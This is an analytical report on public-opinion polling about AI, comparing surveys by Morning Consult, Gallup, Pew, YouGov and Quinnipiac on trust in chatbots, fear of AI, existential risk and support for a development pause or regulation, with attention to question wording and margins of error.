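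Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a shift in the same direction as Morning Consult's surveys. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%. But trust in businesses was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Morning Consult's brand data show a similar pattern, with trust improving through 2025 and then losing part of the gain.

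Young adults' trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% in Gallup's data, and Laughlin puts Gen Z's net trust in AI brands at 4.1, compared with 17.7 for millennials. Among adults aged 65 or over, 48% do not trust AI at all, about double the share among millennials.

### ChatGPT abroad

Morning Consult tracks trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries. These are some of the results for April 2026. Laughlin gives yearly changes for only 15 of the countries.

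| Country | Net trust in ChatGPT | Change since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 80.4 | not given |
| India | 72.5 | +9.9 |
| Brazil | 55.5 | +8.2 |
| Indonesia | 54.8 | +11.0 |
| South Korea | 47.1 | +4.9 |
| Germany | 21.8 | +4.5 |
| United States | 18.0 | −1.4 |
| United Kingdom | 11.2 | +4.6 |
| Sweden | 10.5 | +4.6 |
| Australia | 6.7 | −6.5 |
| Canada | 3.0 | −3.1 |

The United States ranks 22nd in the full list, although Laughlin's text says 21st. Low trust in ChatGPT is common in rich countries, whatever their main language. Sweden, the Netherlands and Russia all score below the United States, and Germany, Italy, Japan and France score at most four points above it. These scores fit poorly with Laughlin's conclusion that distrust is concentrated almost entirely in the English-speaking developed world.

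The yearly changes give the claim a little more support. Of the 15 countries, only the United States, Canada and Australia became less trusting of ChatGPT. But the American decline is small enough to be chance, and trust in ChatGPT rose in the United Kingdom. Net trust in Gemini rose in all 15 countries, including by six points in the United States, so whatever lowered trust in ChatGPT in those three countries did not do the same to every chatbot.

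The highest scores should be interpreted most cautiously, because online samples represent poorer countries less well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) makes this point about another online survey, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, whose Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. Morning Consult's score of 80.4 probably describes Nigerians who take online surveys better than it describes Nigerians in general.

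### How the AI fear gauge works

In its monthly survey of 19 countries, Morning Consult asks people whether AI is a major threat, a minor threat or not a threat to their country. Its AI fear gauge is a weighted average of the answers, excluding "don't know". In Morning Consult's *Gauging Global Consumers' Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (2025), based on interviews from March 24 to April 21, 2025, the United States had the second-highest score and China the second-lowest.

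Morning Consult does not give the weights, so the following example uses invented ones: 100 for a major threat, 50 for a minor threat and 0 for no threat. Suppose 40% of people in a country answer "major", 30% "minor", 10% "not a threat" and 20% "don't know". Without the last group, the shares become 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%, and the score is:

(0.50 × 100) + (0.375 × 50) + (0.125 × 0) = 68.75

If the undecided 20% had answered "not a threat", the score would be 55, even though the same share of people would see a threat. The score can therefore overstate fear in countries where many people have no opinion.

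The choice of weights can also change the ranking. Country A below is polarized, while most people in Country B see a minor threat.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Major threat | 50% | 35% |
| Minor threat | 20% | 55% |
| Not a threat | 30% | 10% |
| Score if "minor" counts as 50 | 60.0 | 62.5 |
| Score if "minor" counts as 25 | 55.0 | 48.8 |

Reasonable weights are unlikely to change the order of the United States and China, which are near opposite ends of the scale, but they could change the order of countries with similar scores.

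Asking about a threat to the nation may also prompt more confident answers in China, as Morning Consult acknowledges, and some Americans may have been thinking of Chinese AI. Answers to a different question suggest that the wording does not fully explain the Chinese result. In a 2025 Ipsos survey, which Stanford HAI reproduces, respondents in China were among the most excited about AI products, and fewer than half were nervous about them.

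### Does distrust of technology companies go with fear of AI?

Morning Consult reports that countries with less trust in the technology industry score higher on the fear gauge. The evidence is a chart that plots each country as one point, using interviews pooled from January to March 2025. Pooling makes each country's position fairly precise, but the chart covers only 19 countries.

Morning Consult gives no correlation coefficient, the number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things move together. With 19 countries, a coefficient must be above about 0.46 or below about −0.46 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 95% level. A coefficient of −0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.83 to −0.20, which covers both very strong and weak links.

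Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause. Distrust of technology companies could make people fear AI, or the reverse, or national wealth could produce both. Morning Consult notes that people in rich countries tend to see AI as more of a threat, perhaps because they have more of the office jobs that chatbots might automate, and trust in the industry has fallen steadily in those countries. It would be useful to test whether the correlation holds among rich countries alone, but that would leave only about ten data points.

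National differences in how people answer surveys could create the same pattern. If people in one country tend to give the favorable answer to any question, they will report high trust and low fear, while people in a more critical country will report low trust and high fear. The chart would then slope downward even if trust and fear were unrelated.

A pattern across countries also may not hold among people within a country. In early 2025, Morning Consult found that higher-income Americans were more likely to see AI as a major threat. But higher-income adults also trusted AI companies more in 2026, when net trust was +11 among those earning $100,000 or more and −22 among those earning under $50,000. The two findings come from different measures and dates, so the comparison is only a rough one.

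Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 survey of 25 countries, provides an independent check and covers 17 of the fear gauge's 19 countries, all except China and Russia. Interviewers telephoned people in most of the richer countries and visited them in person in ten others, including India, Nigeria and Brazil, so the survey reached people whom online panels miss. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about AI and 16% were more excited than concerned.

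Pew's results match the fear gauge's in several places. Americans were again among the most worried. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that 50% of them were concerned, a share matched only by Italy, and that concern was lowest in South Korea (16%) and India (19%). The National (2025) also lists Japan among the least concerned countries, and Japan was low on the fear gauge for a developed country.

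Pew's figures, compared with trust in ChatGPT, provide mixed evidence for a link between trust and fear. India, Nigeria and South Korea combine high trust with low concern, which fits Morning Consult's argument. But Japan also has low concern, and its net trust in ChatGPT is only 21.0, close to Italy's 21.2. In Brazil, about half of adults are more concerned than excited, nearly as large a share as in the United States, yet net trust in ChatGPT is three times the American level.

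## AI as a threat to humanity, and support for a pause and for regulation

In March 2023, technology leaders published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing the most powerful AI systems. On April 3–6, Morning Consult asked 2,203 American adults whether they supported a pause and whether AI might match human abilities or endanger humanity.

### What the April 2023 poll found

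Morning Consult first defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine system able to perform any task a human can, and AI singularity as the point at which AGI exceeds human intelligence. It then asked respondents what they thought existing AI tools were capable of and how concerned they were about each possibility.

| | Existing tools are capable of it | Concerned about it | No opinion on concern |
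|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving AGI | 70% | 59% | 15% |
| Achieving AI singularity | 61% | 58% | 17% |
| Thinking and acting without human input | 61% | 63% | 13% |
| Posing an existential threat to humans | 61% | 63% | 13% |

Forty-four percent of respondents thought existing AI tools were capable of sentience, the ability to perceive and feel. The poll ended with four proposals for regulating AI.

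| Proposal | Support | Oppose | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause on the development of advanced AI | 56% | 21% | 23% |
| An international agreement on the use of AI | 59% | 19% | 23% |
| An international agreement on the governance of AI | 58% | 18% | 24% |
| Shared safety protocols | 65% | 13% | 21% |

Support for a pause hardly differed by party, at 61% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats, so the small number of Republicans in the sample had little effect on the result. Support varied more by age. Two-thirds of adults aged 65 or over supported a pause, while 37% of Gen Z adults were in favor and 38% were against.

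### Problems with the questions

Before the capability questions, Morning Consult told respondents that some technology companies claimed their AI platforms had shown signs of AGI, and that Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others had called for a pause until the risks were manageable. It did not mention anyone who disagreed. Respondents read this text and answered a dozen items on AI's abilities and dangers before they reached the question about a pause.

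The capability questions also had no "don't know" option. Almost a third of respondents (32%) had heard nothing at all about AI singularity, but they still had to say whether existing tools could achieve it. When Morning Consult asked how concerned people were about an existential threat, and did allow "don't know", 13% chose it. Suppose the same share would have chosen it on the capability question, and that they came from the 38% who answered "yes, probably" and the 27% who answered "no, probably not", in proportion to the size of each group:

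61 − 13 × 38 / (38 + 27) = 53

A small majority would still have seen a threat, but 53% is a weaker finding than 61%.

"Capable of" is ambiguous too. In April 2023, no AI tool could do everything a human can, so many of the 70% presumably meant that the tools might lead to AGI one day.

### Are AI users keener on a pause?

In its article on the poll, Morning Consult reported that weekly AI users were more likely than the general public to support a pause. It suggested that "more interaction with AI leads to more concern", perhaps because users had seen chatbots make things up. The percentages are correct, but the difference between them mostly reflects how many people in each group had an opinion.

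| | Weekly AI users (355) | Non-users (1,471) |
|---|---|---|
| Support a pause | 64% | 52% |
| Oppose a pause | 28% | 18% |
| No opinion | 8% | 30% |
| Support minus opposition | +35 points | +35 points |
| Support among those with an opinion | 69% | 75% |

Users were more likely than non-users both to support a pause and to oppose one, because fewer of them had no opinion. Among people with an opinion, support was six points lower among users than among non-users. The margin of error for that difference is 5.7 points by the standard formula, or 6.7 with the design effect of 1.38 used earlier. The difference is therefore weak evidence that users were less supportive of a pause, and there is no sign that they were more supportive.

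Weekly users were more concerned than non-users about an existential threat (70% vs. 60%), but here too the gap narrows when people with no opinion are left out (74% vs. 73%).

The gap on the capability question is harder to explain this way because everyone had to answer it. 69% of weekly users said existing tools could pose an existential threat, compared with 58% of non-users. Users may really see more danger. But 30% of weekly users also said existing tools were "definitely" capable of sentience, compared with 6% of non-users. Almost a third of weekly users belonged to the "All Non-Christian" group, whose answers showed signs of carelessness. Some weekly users may have said yes regardless of the question.

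That month, YouGov found a similar pattern in views on a pause. People who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least as likely as other Americans to support one, more likely to oppose one, and much less likely to be unsure.

### How much the wording of a pause matters

YouGov also tested whether describing the open letter affected people's answers. In a poll of 1,000 adult citizens on April 7–11, it randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. An earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 adults had used the second version.

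| Question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult: a pause on advanced AI, no length given | 56% | 21% |
| YouGov: a six-month pause, no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov: the same, after describing the letter and its fears | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov: the same, after describing the letter and its critics | 60% | 20% |
| YouGov, earlier poll: after describing the letter and its fears | 69% | 13% |

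YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one. With about 333 people per version, the margin of error for a difference between two versions is about 7.5 points.

The drop from 69% to 61% on identical wording is larger than chance would usually produce. YouGov ran the first poll shortly after the letter came out, so some of the early support may have faded with the news coverage. The two polls also asked different questions beforehand. Morning Consult's 56% is close to YouGov's result for the plainest version, which suggests naming Musk and Wozniak did not inflate support by much.

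Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four choices about the pace of AI development instead of asking a yes-or-no question. In September 2026, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Some people who "somewhat" supported a pause in 2023 might have chosen a slowdown if offered one.

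### Why estimates of existential fear range from 20% to 73%

In May 2026, Laughlin reported that 20% of Americans agreed there was a real risk that AI companies' products would end human civilization. Results from other pollsters show why the difference between this figure and the 61% of April 2023 doesn't reflect a collapse in fear.

| Poll | Statement or question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
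| Morning Consult, April 2023 | Existing AI tools are capable of posing an existential threat to humans | 61% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI could threaten civilization | 61% |
| Laughlin, May 2026 | There is a real risk that AI companies' products will end civilization | 20% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

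The last two polls were less than five months apart. Quinnipiac interviewed people after warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised concern but are very unlikely to have raised it by 53 points.

It is easier to agree that something "could potentially" happen than that there is a "real risk" it will. Most of the high figures also include people with mild views. Fewer people gave the strongest answers. 23% said in April 2023 that existing tools could "definitely" pose an existential threat, and 18% to 19% told YouGov they were "very concerned" about extinction. Both results are close to the 2026 figure of 20%, but Quinnipiac's "very concerned" share was higher, at 38%.

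The format of Laughlin's question probably lowered the figure further. The statement about civilization was one of 16 criticisms of AI companies, and none of them got more than 39% agreement. People working through a long list tend to pick out the few items that matter most to them. Another item shows how large this effect can be. In the list, 38% agreed that AI products threaten people's jobs. Five months earlier, 69% of registered voters had agreed that AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities, in a Morning Consult poll published as Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which asked about each statement separately. If the list lowered agreement about civilization in the same proportion, the 20% would correspond to about 36% in a separate question:

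20 × 69 / 38 = 36

The two job questions differ in wording and population, so this is only a rough guide.

Asking about a single danger can exaggerate concern. YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, and AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of respondents were concerned about an alien invasion. Before YouGov named any cause, 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than were later concerned about AI alone. This is illogical, since extinction by AI is one kind of extinction. YouGov attributes it to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it.

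"Existential threat" may also mean different things to different people. In YouGov's poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. Morning Consult found almost no difference by age that month, with 63% of adults under 35 and 64% of those aged 65 or over concerned about an existential threat. Many older respondents may have taken the phrase to mean a serious danger to society rather than extinction.

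### What the repeated questions show

YouGov asked its extinction question in both April 2023 polls. In the second, it dropped the earlier questions that might have alarmed people and let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. The result was 46% in both, so the figure seems fairly robust, but two polls in one month cannot show a trend.

The surveys that cover several years measure broader worries. Konduparty reports in the American Bazaar that 73% of respondents to a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll were concerned about the increasing use of AI, up from 68% in a similar survey in 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) found that concern about AI in daily life was as common in June 2026 as in the summer of 2023.

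When YouGov repeated questions from March later in 2025, 63% of people were "very concerned" about deepfakes, 50% about dependence on technology, 49% about loss of creativity and drive, and 46% about less face-to-face contact. Each figure was five points higher than in March, which looks more like a general change in mood, or in the sample, than a reaction to any particular danger.

None of these series fell. It would be surprising if fear of extinction had dropped by two-thirds over the same period.

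### The Axios polls of 2023

Morning Consult surveyed another 2,203 adults for the news site Axios on August 10–13, 2023. Axios reported that nearly two-thirds thought humans would definitely or probably lose control of AI. Of those, 54% (about 35% of all respondents) expected it within five years. More people were pessimistic about the future of AI (36%) than optimistic (26%).

Two of the results cast doubt on how Morning Consult interpreted its April poll. In August, only 22% said AI was already smarter than humans, although 61% had said in April that existing tools were capable of achieving singularity. This supports the reading that the April respondents were describing what AI might become. About a third of adults were "very concerned" about AI's development whether or not they used chatbots, which seems inconsistent with the idea that using AI makes people more worried.

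Morning Consult's *Growing AI Concerns Among U.S. Adults* combined the August survey with a second one of the same size, conducted on October 27–29. The surveys were only eleven weeks apart, so even a clear change in concern could reflect a brief burst of news.

### Support for regulation

Morning Consult polled Americans about regulating AI as early as 2017. In the firm's late April 2023 poll, 43% of adults said the government should regulate AI more and 10% said it should regulate AI less, according to Tech Brew.

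This suggests less support for regulation than for a pause, which is odd because a pause is more drastic. The difference is probably because a question about "more" or "less" regulation also allows for people who are content with the current level. Among those who took a side, 81% wanted more regulation, compared with 73% who supported a pause.

Questions about a federal regulator vary even more. In a summer 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI development, 56% of voters supported federal regulation over self-regulation by technology companies and 14% did not, according to the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development*. In the August poll for Axios, only 26% said a new federal agency was the best option, while one in three said nobody could regulate AI effectively. Many people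 apparently prefer a federal regulator to self-regulation without having much faith in either.

Other pollsters have found that more people want stronger rules than weaker ones. In 2024, 58% of adults told Pew they worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found that Americans thought the government was not doing enough. YouGov's closest question is about a pause, which 57% supported in the plainest version. That is almost the same as Pew's figure, but a person could easily want stricter rules and oppose a pause.

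By September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll had found 86% in favor of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% against. Support was 21 points higher than for shared safety protocols in Morning Consult's April 2023 poll, but much of the gap comes from people with no opinion. Among those with an opinion, support was 91% in Quinnipiac's poll and 83% in Morning Consult's. The remaining difference could come from the wording, the sample or a real change in opinion. Quinnipiac also found that 91% thought it important to establish "guardrails" for AI, but few people would object to such a vague term.

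### Trust in government to regulate AI

People can want AI regulation without trusting the politicians who would oversee it. In the August 2023 poll for Axios, 35% of Democrats had "a lot" of trust in President Biden to oversee AI regulation, and 40% of Republicans had the same trust in Donald Trump.

The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, commissioned a Morning Consult poll of 1,800 registered voters, conducted December 17–19, 2025. The group reported that 36% trusted the Trump administration a great deal or a fair amount to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, while 55% trusted it "not a lot" or "not at all".

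This question came last in the survey, after questions about several possible harms of AI, a White House dinner for technology executives, and whether the administration was too close to "Big Tech". That order probably lowered trust, though it is impossible to tell by how much. Opinions of the president must also have mattered. The share of respondents who answered "not at all" (39%) is close to the share of Democrats in the sample (38%), although the published results do not show how each party answered.

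The same poll included a question about President Trump's executive order restricting state AI laws. Voters favored letting states pass their own laws by 57% to 24%. The question's wording presented "local needs and concerns" as the reason for state laws and the burden that different rules place on companies as the reason for a ban. More voters might have supported a ban if the question had included a reason that appealed to ordinary people, such as having the same protections in every state.

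Another poll that month, which did not name the president, got a slightly better result for the federal government. Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) reports that 42% were confident that federal agencies would ensure proper guardrails, the lowest score of any institution in the survey. Fathom, the nonprofit behind the poll, promotes independent organizations that would check AI systems, so low trust in federal agencies supports its case for them.

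In its May 2026 survey with the Washington AI Network, Morning Consult asked adults whose judgment on AI regulation they would trust more, an AI company's chief executive or their member of Congress. Of those surveyed, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% chose the chief executive, and 40% were not sure. The network released the results on the day of its annual gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all have a stake in AI regulation.

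The pairing left out independent scientists, the group people trusted most. In a separate question, 54% trusted them "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, compared with 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress.

The network also highlighted that the heaviest AI users preferred the chief executive to Congress by 44% to 34%. These users made up 18% of the sample, or about 270 people, so the margin of error for the ten-point lead is about 10.5 points, and the two could be tied among heavy users. Heavy users still differ from the public as a whole, which preferred Congress by eight points.

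Congress's lead does not mean Americans trust the government with AI more generally. In the survey Laughlin reported the same month, the federal government had a net score of −28 for using AI responsibly, the lowest of 16 groups and well below the score for AI companies.
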